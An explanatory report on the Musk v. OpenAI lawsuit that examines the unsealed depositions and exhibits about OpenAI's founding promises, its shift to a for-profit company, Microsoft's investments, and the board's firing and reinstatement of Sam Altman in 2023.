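# The depositions unsealed in Musk v. OpenAI in January 2026

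## The lawsuit and how the testimony became public

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit in the federal district court in Oakland, California. Elon Musk sued ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. He accused them of turning a charity he had paid for into a business. In January 2026 thousands of pages of evidence from the case became public, including parts of the sworn testimony of Altman, Brockman and other people close to the events. A jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide what OpenAI's founders had promised him. The testimony bears on that question and on why OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

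### The parties and the dispute

The two sides agree on most of the basic history, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out in her ruling of 15 January 2026, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. They wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. They agreed that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology and would not exist for anyone's private gain. Musk gave about $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office space up to September 2020. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable income for 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, so Musk gave a little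 over a quarter of it.

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July. Musk says the founders assured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while they planned otherwise, and that he grasped the extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft committed a further $10 billion. OpenAI says he knew of the plans, had wanted a for-profit himself as long as he controlled it, and sued to slow down a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

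Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed the federal suit in August 2024. According to OpenAI, Musk and xAI brought 26 claims in the federal suit, and the judge dismissed 13, including breach of an express contract and racketeering. In April 2025 she split the case into two phases, with the competition-law claims in the second. In October 2025 Musk dropped his claim that an unwritten contract existed.

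Four claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained for the first phase: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (deception by someone who owes the victim a special duty of loyalty) and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at another's expense). The main claim against Microsoft was that it knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties. Musk sought $79 billion to $134 billion in damages from the two companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026).

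### The legal terms

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated property for the charitable purpose the donor specified. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates this duty, but a gift the hospital may spend as it likes does not. Musk said he had given OpenAI money on the conditions that it be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he had made general-purpose gifts without conditions.

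Musk had paid much of the money into donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can advise on which charities receive it. Some of the rest went through YC.org, which received gifts on OpenAI's behalf until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. OpenAI therefore argued that Musk was not the settlor, the person whose gift creates the trust, or at least not a settlor with a right to sue.

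California's statute of limitations for fraud, the deadline for suing, is three years from when the plaintiff discovered the fraud or should have discovered it. Musk filed in August 2024, so whether his fraud claim was on time depended largely on what he knew, or should have known, before August 2021.

Summary judgment is a ruling that decides a claim without a trial because no important fact is in real dispute. The judge has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion and may not decide which witness is telling the truth. At the hearing, Gonzalez Rogers said that part of the case was "whether a jury believes the people who will testify", the journalist Alex Heath reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

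Much of the evidence for such a motion comes from depositions, in which the parties' lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. A court reporter takes down every word, and no judge is in the room. Sutskever's deposition took place in San Francisco on 1 October 2025 and was still going at eight in the evening. Lawyers for Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft and Sutskever attended. The phrase "object to form" appears throughout the transcript. Lawyers say it to preserve an objection to a question's wording for a judge to consider later, and the witness normally answers anyway. More forcefully, a lawyer can instruct the witness not to answer, as Sutskever's did when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what Sutskever's OpenAI shares had been worth when the board fired Altman.

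The value of Sutskever's stake still became public through an exhibit, a document such as an email, text or private note that a party files as evidence. In this exhibit, a text exchange from November 2023, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that buying out the staff's shares would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's or $29 billion with them. Heath therefore reported that Sutskever's stake was worth $4 billion. An exhibit records what someone wrote at the time but doesn't explain it, and witnesses explain it in depositions only years later, with a lawyer beside them.

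Sealing is the court's permission to keep part of the record from the public. While lawyers are still gathering evidence, a protective order lets them mark testimony as confidential, and Molo complained during the session that Sutskever's side had marked his testimony "highly confidential from the outset". Such material is harder to keep secret once a party attaches it to a motion, because the public has a presumptive right to see what a judge is asked to rely on. The party then files a redacted version for the public and asks the judge to seal the redacted parts. In the public copy of OpenAI's motion, for example, its lawyers wrote that Musk, under oath, "offered no facts, only evasion", but the text that follows is redacted.

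### How the record grew

OpenAI filed that motion on 17 October 2025 and asked for summary judgment on all four claims against it. Microsoft filed a separate motion the same month. Musk did not ask for summary judgment. His lawyers only had to show that there were real disputes of fact, and they answered each motion with many exhibits and transcript pages.

The lawyers chose these pages to win or defeat two motions, which matters for how one reads the testimony. OpenAI wanted the judge to see Musk recalling that he had suspected a swindle as early as 2017, because an early suspicion would start the time limit for suing. Musk wanted her to see Brockman being questioned about his private notes. Neither motion depended on Altman's firing, so the testimony about the board became public largely as a by-product. The lawyers at Sutskever's deposition were still arguing about whether the firing belonged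 in the case. OpenAI's lawyer said that a magistrate judge, a junior judge who handles disputes over evidence, had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. Sutskever's lawyer thought the ruling covered the firing but not the board's process.

Most of the depositions are hard to date exactly. Heath dates them only to 2025. Musk must have testified before 17 October, since OpenAI's motion of that day refers to his answers. Microsoft filed Nadella's testimony with its October motion.

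Sutskever's transcript was the first to become public. At the end of the deposition, Molo refused to treat it as finished because Sutskever's side had not handed over a memo about Brockman and would not put a value on his shares. Molo said he would take both matters to the court. On 3 November, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a judge told an OpenAI co-founder to "exercise more restraint" after he contested a magistrate judge's order about his part in the case. Law360's summary does not name him, but it calls him a former executive, which fits Sutskever. The transcript pages then in circulation include both disputes, so a filing about them is probably what made the pages public. By 6 November, a blog post, *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), described the transcript as having "dropped this week". Other exhibits also became public that month, including a February 2023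 message in which Altman asked Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director who also worked for Musk, whether he should praise Musk in public.

The larger release came around the hearing of 7 January 2026. On 16 January, Heath wrote that thousands of pages had been unsealed the previous week, which was the week of the hearing. However, the documents do not seem to have been released all at once. Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails*, which reproduces a Business Insider report, says more than 100 documents were unsealed on a Tuesday but does not give the date. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents for its history of Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI, and *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, by the Slashdot contributor theodp, dates the release of many of them to a Friday, apparently 16 January. The judge had ruled on sealing the day before, which may explain the timing. On 20 January,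 Mike Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, still described Brockman's notes and his testimony about them as having emerged "in recent days".

### Who testified, and for whom

Readers can trace some of the transcripts to the side that filed them by using the judge's citations in the January ruling, which FindLaw reproduces. The corporate witnesses in the table are people a company picks to answer questions on its behalf.

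| Witness | Part in the events | Source of the testimony cited in the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Co-founder, donor and plaintiff | Musk's lawyers; OpenAI relied on it too |
| Jared Birchall | Head of Musk's family office | Musk's lawyers |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president of OpenAI | Musk's lawyers |
| OpenAI's corporate witness | Spoke for OpenAI on its structure and the transfer of its assets | Musk's lawyers |
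| Satya Nadella | Chief executive of Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Microsoft's corporate witness | Spoke for Microsoft on its investments | Microsoft |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder; chief executive of OpenAI since 2019 | No citation |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist; voted as a director to remove Altman | No citation |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer in 2023; gave Sutskever most of the screenshots for his memo to the board | No citation |
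| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Independent directors who took part in firing Altman | No citation |

The last four rows hold nearly all the testimony about the firing, but the ruling doesn't show which side filed which pages from those witnesses. This would be useful to know because Musk's lawyers are likely to have picked pages that are among the worst for Altman, and OpenAI pages that are among the worst for the board.

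### What stayed closed

In a footnote to the January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers granted the parties' joint request to keep some of the material sealed. She said that many of the requests concerned information with no bearing on the motions, and that she would reconsider the sealing if the same documents became trial exhibits. Some of the material became public during the trial in the spring of 2026, when GeekWire reported on newly unredacted documents naming the people Microsoft's executives had vetoed or endorsed for OpenAI's board in November 2023.

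The transcripts have large gaps. The plain text of Sutskever's transcript that circulated starts at page 128 and jumps from page 132 to 166, from 169 to 300 and from 312 to 349. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* refers to a transcript of 365 pages, which may well be the length of the original, but the public had far less. Readers cannot tell whether Sutskever qualified an answer in the missing pages.

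Both sides also quoted selectively, and one case can be checked. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply posted on 16 January, prints a longer passage from the notes of that call, in which Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a form of for-profit corporation. The omitted words change the meaning considerably. OpenAI's longer passages are also a selection, which it offered as "just a few examples". Neither side disputes that the documents are real, and the judge noted that the parties might disagree about what the exhibits meant but not about whether they existed.

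Some of the most quotable testimony is in the lawyers' words. In one passage that Heath reprinted, a lawyer asked McCauley about six incidents in turn, and whether each had contributed to the decision to fire Altman. She agreed every time, three times with just "yes". Her answers are sworn evidence that the incidents mattered to her, but the lawyer selected and described them.

The January ruling and OpenAI's reply are available in full, and OpenAI's motion is available with redactions. Most people have relied on journalists' excerpts from the depositions. Heath's article is the most widely useful selection, though he read far more than he published. Several of his items about Microsoft, including the terms of the company's 2021 and 2023 investments, come from a brief by Musk's lawyers, not from testimony.

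## Promises to Musk and the move to a for-profit company, 2015 to 2025

Musk's claims depend on what the founders agreed in 2015 and on what Altman and Brockman told him in September 2017, after talks about a for-profit company broke down. Emails and private notes from the time document both fairly well. The depositions add Brockman's explanation of what he had meant and some detail on how OpenAI and Microsoft built the business that followed.

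### The founding terms

In June 2015 Altman emailed Musk a plan for an AI lab. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk replied "Agree on all", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of trial exhibits. The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware that December formally barred private gain. It qualified the promise of openness, committing OpenAI only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

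The words "when applicable" gave OpenAI a lot of discretion, and Musk seems to have accepted early on that openness would have limits. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate and dropped the reference to open source. OpenAI now promised only to distribute the technology for the public benefit, again "when applicable", as it set out in its motion for summary judgment.

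None of these terms explicitly rules out a for-profit subsidiary. In November 2015, Musk told Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary company). That month he also proposed an independent charity that would put any surplus into its own reserves, which is closer to what the founders set up. OpenAI did not mention any agreement with Musk when it applied for its tax exemption in 2016.

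### The 2017 negotiations

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed. Sutskever wrote to Musk on 12 July that AGI might require up to $10 billion of hardware, and that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. The next day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk had said in a meeting that a nonprofit was right early on but might not be any longer, and that he and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI (2024) published these messages in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. When an OpenAI system beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 in August, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

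The main dispute was over control. In September Jared Birchall of Musk's family office sent Musk a table of shares in the proposed company, with 51.2% for Musk and 11.01% each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Birchall described it as Brockman and Sutskever's proposal, so they were apparently willing at that point to give Musk a majority. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, which would leave him with about 25% of the influence. On 15 September his side registered a public benefit corporation, which the founders called a "B-corp". This is a for-profit company that must also weigh a stated public purpose.

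Altman told the jury in May 2026 that Musk had refused to sign anything that would make his control temporary. When the others asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died, he said maybe he should pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Brockman testified that Musk rejected proposals to limit his authority, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026) reported. The emails support the main point of their testimony, though both men are defendants and their memories of a conversation nine years earlier favor their side.

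On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they were thinking about their own financial return. Musk replied nine minutes later, telling them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" and saying he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay".

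Altman answered, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Zilis relayed to Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit. In FindLaw's copy of the January ruling, the judge described this as an assurance Brockman gave Zilis by email, while OpenAI's lawyers called it a second-hand report. The Verge's account fits the lawyers' description better, since it describes an email from Zilis to Musk.

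OpenAI argued that these statements were "at best, expressions of present feeling". That fairly describes Altman's sentence on its own, but Musk had just said that he wouldn't pay without a firm commitment, and he could reasonably have taken an enthusiastic reply as a response to that condition. Zilis's email weakens this reading. She told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever knew they would still have to guarantee that they wouldn't leave to do something else, so he had reason to know that he didn't yet have the commitment he wanted.

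OpenAI says that within weeks Musk was arguing that merging with Tesla was the only way to pay for AGI. The judge listed a proposal to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" among the 2017 options and attributed it to Musk, but the phrase comes from an early 2018 email by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and said Karpathy was right.

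### Brockman's notes

Under California law, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. Brockman's private notes therefore became very important to Musk's case, because they are the closest thing to a record of what one of the defendants was thinking.

In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), The Verge's version of Heath's article, printed Brockman's deposition answers about the second remark. Brockman said that if OpenAI was going to create a for-profit, he had started to think about what financial reward would motivate him, "as a secondary consideration" after the mission. Musk's lawyer asked how important the money was, and Brockman said it "definitely mattered". When pressed, he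 agreed that getting to $1 billion had been a motivation.

Brockman conceded a motive in these answers, but wanting to get rich from a for-profit that Musk was himself negotiating is not deceit. The date of the line matters more. Atkins (2026) reported in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* that Brockman wrote it just days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. If so, it looks much worse for him. The judge dated the line only to September. In the same exhibit, Brockman considered the downsides of "accepting Elon's terms". Musk withdrew his terms for the for-profit on 20 September, so Brockman may have written at least some of the exhibit before he gave any assurance.

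The two sides fought most over the notes of 6 November 2017. In its reply of 16 January 2026, OpenAI printed longer versions of the passages that Musk's lawyers had quoted, and the extra text changes the meaning of some passages much more than others.

Musk's lawyers quoted "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" as proof of a secret plan. In the fuller notes, Sutskever has "some pref for b-corp" but "can be made happy in the non-profit world", which sounds more like a preference than a plan. This doesn't help Altman much, because less than seven weeks after telling Musk how enthusiastic he was about the nonprofit, he told Brockman and Sutskever that if the nonprofit wouldn't make them happy, "let's figure out the b-corp".

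Brockman also wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as worry about hiding the plan, and the judge thought a jury could read it as evidence that Brockman intended to deceive. In the next lines, which Musk's lawyers left out, Brockman drafted what they should say instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. OpenAI adds that Musk had asked them in October to "commit" by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicitation agreement. On this reading, Brockman was working out what he could say without lying, and the fuller passage clearly favours OpenAI. This is consistent with his record of what they then told Musk, which was that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and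 raise money there.

Musk can still reasonably ask why nobody had corrected the impression he got in September if Brockman felt in November that he couldn't honestly claim to be committed. OpenAI says the preference for a B-corp wasn't hidden from Musk and his staff, and mentions that Brockman and Sutskever discussed one with Zilis in October.

Another passage is harder for OpenAI to explain, and is probably the best evidence for Musk in the notes. Brockman imagined a "very nasty fight" over turning OpenAI into a for-profit, and wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting one, "just without him". Musk's lawyers cut the last three words. With them restored, the dishonesty is about excluding Musk rather than about the for-profit itself, and it is part of a future that Brockman was only imagining. But this context weakens the evidence only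 a little, because Brockman himself chose the word "correctly" and had written shortly before that "the true answer is that we want him out".

Brockman wrote the most famous line after he and Sutskever had met Musk. He said "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting to a B-corp without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In the longer version, Musk had just complained that he never expected to provide 70% of the cash, but had encouraged them to try raising more. Brockman thought the meeting had gone as well as it could have. The line was therefore a reason he gave himself for not converting, which counts against the idea that he had already decided to convert. It also gave Musk a moral argument that OpenAI couldn't easily answer, because Brockman later helped build a for-profit without him. OpenAI says that by then Musk had quit and told them to find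 their own path.

Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". The entry suggests that the resolve of 6 November was weak, though "maybe" is not a decision. OpenAI's reply does not discuss the entry.

The longer notes of the September call favour OpenAI on a narrower point, because they show that Musk plainly did not object to a for-profit in principle. He talked about a B-corp or C-corp, asked how to make the transition, said that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form", and offered to work out the details of the B-corp the next day. But he said this before 20 September, so it can't settle what he was entitled to believe after he had ended the talks and the others had told him they were happy with the nonprofit.

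By January 2018 the message to Musk was more mixed. Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". In the same email he reported a "very large appetite for investments" and said Altman was working on a new fundraising structure. Musk left the board three weeks later.

### Brockman at trial

Brockman testified in May 2026 that he had never made a commitment to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). He disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*). Musk's lawyer Molo asked why he hadn't given $29 billion of it to the nonprofit, since his goal had been $1 billion. Brockman replied that he and others had put "blood, sweat,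 and tears" into the company after Musk left.

Molo contrasted this fortune with the $100,000 that Brockman had offered to donate when OpenAI was starting up. Brockman admitted in his deposition and at trial that he never donated it. In the deposition he also said he didn't believe Altman had given the $10 million mentioned in the same email as Brockman's offer, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). Molo asked several times whether all this made him "morally bankrupt", and Brockman said he didn't think so, WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reported. The exchange probably hurt him with the public, but it is weak evidence of what he intended in 2017, because nobody then knew what the company would be worth.

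### OpenAI LP and the transfer of assets

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft that he planned a commercial venture in AI training hardware. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no inside knowledge of what Musk had agreed to, but a year before the for-profit existed, he saw the same problem that Musk later sued over.

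In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a capped-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. In a draft term sheet from August 2018, OpenAI had advised investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said that the mission took precedence over profit. The nonprofit's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit alone.

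The nonprofit kept control of the for-profit. OpenAI's corporate witness testified that the nonprofit transferred to it "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed up to then, along with all its employees. The same witness put the overall cap on investors' profits "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would receive whatever remained after investors reached that cap. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the size of the cap.

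### Microsoft's investments

The judge gave these figures for Microsoft's three main investments. The multiples follow from them.

| Date | Investment | Limit on Microsoft's return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 at first |

For example, if without a limit OpenAI's profits would have earned Microsoft $30 billion on its 2019 investment, Microsoft would have kept $20 billion, or 20 times its money, and given up the other $10 billion. The nonprofit would have received its remainder only after the other investors had reached their limits too. The 2023 limit rose by 20% a year from January 2025, starting with an increase from $60 billion to $72 billion. At that rate it would double about every four years.

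In a brief, Musk's lawyers gave the limit on Microsoft's return from its first investment as 2,000% of $1 billion, which is $20 billion and matches the ruling. A heading in Heath's article puts the cap at $500 billion, but this looks like a misreading of the same brief, which he quotes beneath it. The lawyers wrote that Scott told Nadella in November 2018 that OpenAI's planned structure offered returns "capped at $500B", which seems to be a limit for all investors together.

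Musk's lawyers used Microsoft's internal emails to argue that these limits restricted very little. According to their brief, Microsoft's chief financial officer wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". They also wrote that Microsoft cut its first investment from a planned $2 billion to $1 billion, hoping to "press OpenAI to commercialize". By their account, the 2023 deal gave Microsoft 49% of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit 2% until investors had received $261 billion.

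The contracts also limited what OpenAI could do with its technology. In 2019 Microsoft received an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make it open source. In October 2020 Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because they were "effectively owning" what the judge took to be OpenAI. Nadella said at that meeting that they needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". Asked in his deposition whether Microsoft's progress in AI had been slower than he liked, Nadella said yes, adding that a chief executive should always be dissatisfied and that others were achieving things Microsoft wanted to match.

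### Valuation, outside investments and the 2025 conversion

In Altman's deposition, a lawyer asked whether he agreed that OpenAI was worth at least $500 billion. Altman said this was the price between willing buyers and sellers, "so I won't argue with it". He said he would "absolutely love to buy" shares at a valuation of $300 billion or somewhat more, but at $500 billion "things need to go right".

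Altman had told Musk in 2018 that he was inclined to take no equity in OpenAI because he liked "being completely unconflicted". But in his deposition, when asked which companies he had personally invested in through the start-up investor Y Combinator had done business with OpenAI, he named Reddit. He said that Helion, a fusion power company in which Heath describes him as the largest investor, had not done so yet, but that OpenAI intended to buy from it "if the technology works". He couldn't give a full list and referred the lawyer to OpenAI's conflicts committee. These answers establish that he had outside interests, but not that they changed any decision. The board took up a separate matter, the OpenAI Startup Fund, in 2023. Brockman testified at trial that he too had invested in Helion, and in two of OpenAI's computing suppliers, Cerebras and CoreWeave.

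By February 2022 OpenAI was considering replacing its structure. That month Altman shared plans with Microsoft whose objectives included removing the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", meaning the legal risk of a charity serving private interests. The nonprofit ultimately kept control. In September 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum under which Microsoft could exchange its investments for shares, and in October OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. Shares in the new company have no fixed limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all returns above the old caps and received a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. In May, Brockman said the stake was 27% of the company and worth more than $150 billion.

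OpenAI says this is "the exact structure" that Musk agreed to in 2017. The comparison has some merit, because the legal form is the same and a nonprofit still exists beside the company. But in 2017 Musk was negotiating for a majority of the shares and initial control, and he has neither in the company OpenAI built.

OpenAI negotiated the conversion with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In a pretrial order in March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to tell the jury that the negotiations had taken place, but not to describe their details or what the attorneys general decided.

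## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

By November 2023 the OpenAI nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were independent directors. On 16 November Sutskever and the three independents signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati interim chief executive, as Field reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). OpenAI announced the change the next day, saying Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within days more than 750 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman had returned as chief executive.

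The announcement included no examples. The depositions contain many, but they come from people who helped bring about the firing, so none is a neutral witness. Gonzalez Rogers left the firing out of the factual background to her January ruling (FindLaw's copy). At trial, however, Musk's lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

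### Toner on the months before the firing

Before the firing, the board was trying to add members, including an expert in AI safety. Heath names four researchers it considered: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with a lawyer that Altman was dragging his feet, and said he had contributed significantly to a deadlock. She recalled that his own candidates generally had "more of a commercial startup background".

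A chief executive is entitled to prefer directors with business experience, so this isn't misconduct on its own. But the four votes to remove Altman would not have been a majority if the board had included two more of his allies. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had such a majority only after several directors left in quick succession.

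Toner also described an attempt in April 2023 to remove D'Angelo from the board. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose product Poe lets users access language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had already discussed conflicts of interest in detail and decided that a director should not be closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which Quora was not doing. Altman nevertheless emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large. When Toner objected, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that communication inside the company was difficult because D'Angelo was both a customer and a director.

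Toner persuaded Altman by phone to raise the problem with D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had either not had the conversation or had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director. Her evidence about the emails and the phone call is good because she took part in them, but she did not witness anything Altman said to D'Angelo. The motive is her inference, though the change of reason supports it.

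The board learned of Altman's role in the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, after people at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked. He emailed the board to find out, and Toner said the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. They already wondered whether OpenAI was being fair to its investors by giving engineering time to the fund's companies. Altman was also a director who was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI, and he had not told them about the fund.

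At trial, Altman said he never received any money from the fund. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that he had been its general partner, the party that controls a fund, only temporarily, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that he was profiting, but it doesn't address Toner's other complaint, that he should have told the board.

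Toner's last example concerned Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left the board to run for president. Altman wanted to give Hurd's campaign several hundred thousand dollars of his own money, even though he expected Hurd to return to the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo called it very inappropriate. Toner thought the proposal showed "total disregard for the board's independence". That seems a little strong, since Altman told the directors beforehand and accepted their answer, but Hurd could hardly have supervised Altman after taking such a large donation from him.

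### The six incidents that McCauley confirmed

McCauley's brief answers to the lawyer's list cover more than Toner's evidence, but in less detail. Three of the six incidents involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. The table compares her answers with the other testimony.

| Incident, as the lawyer described it | Witnesses | How directly they knew |
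|---|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | McCauley, Toner | First-hand, as directors |
| He said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | McCauley | A director could know what he told the board, but not what the safety board had approved without asking someone |
| He didn't disclose that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without safety board review | McCauley | A director could know that he hadn't mentioned it, but would have learned about the test from others |
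| He didn't tell the board before ChatGPT's release | McCauley, Toner, Zilis | First-hand, as directors |
| He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board | McCauley | First-hand on what she had said, probably second-hand on what he claimed |
| He falsely said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety board review | McCauley, Murati, Sutskever | Murati spoke to Altman herself; McCauley saw screenshots; Sutskever relied on Murati |

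The evidence on ChatGPT is the strongest, because three directors gave consistent accounts of something they experienced themselves. Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She said this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Zilis, who was still a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". She has an obvious reason to favour Musk, since his own lawyer said they had "at times a romantic relationship", but on this point she only confirms what the others said.

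The safety board incidents are better evidence about whether Altman told people the truth about the review procedure than about whether the models were dangerous. Toner said that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A model that had skipped the review was therefore not necessarily more dangerous than one that had passed it.

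McCauley answered some of the lawyers' questions about a Wall Street Journal article on the firing, and some of their wording may have come from it. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Gonzalez Rogers excluded as hearsay testimony that quoted or responded to that article. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered as proof that what it says is true. She allowed questions about an article that Toner and McCauley had written for The Economist. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the jury later watched parts of McCauley's deposition on video, in which she seemed nervous and at times spoke haltingly.

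### Sutskever's memo

The independent directors already knew what Sutskever thought of Altman when they asked Sutskever for written evidence. Toner said the process began when Sutskever raised serious concerns with her in a conversation. Sutskever said the request for a memo most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots, or something similar.

Sutskever's memo ran to 52 pages. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He didn't send it to Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

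At trial Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering the evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His deposition suggests a less organised effort. He said that "planning" was the wrong word because removing Altman had not been feasible before, and that the directors had asked him to collect the screenshots.

Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo and asked Sutskever what he had checked:

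- He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.
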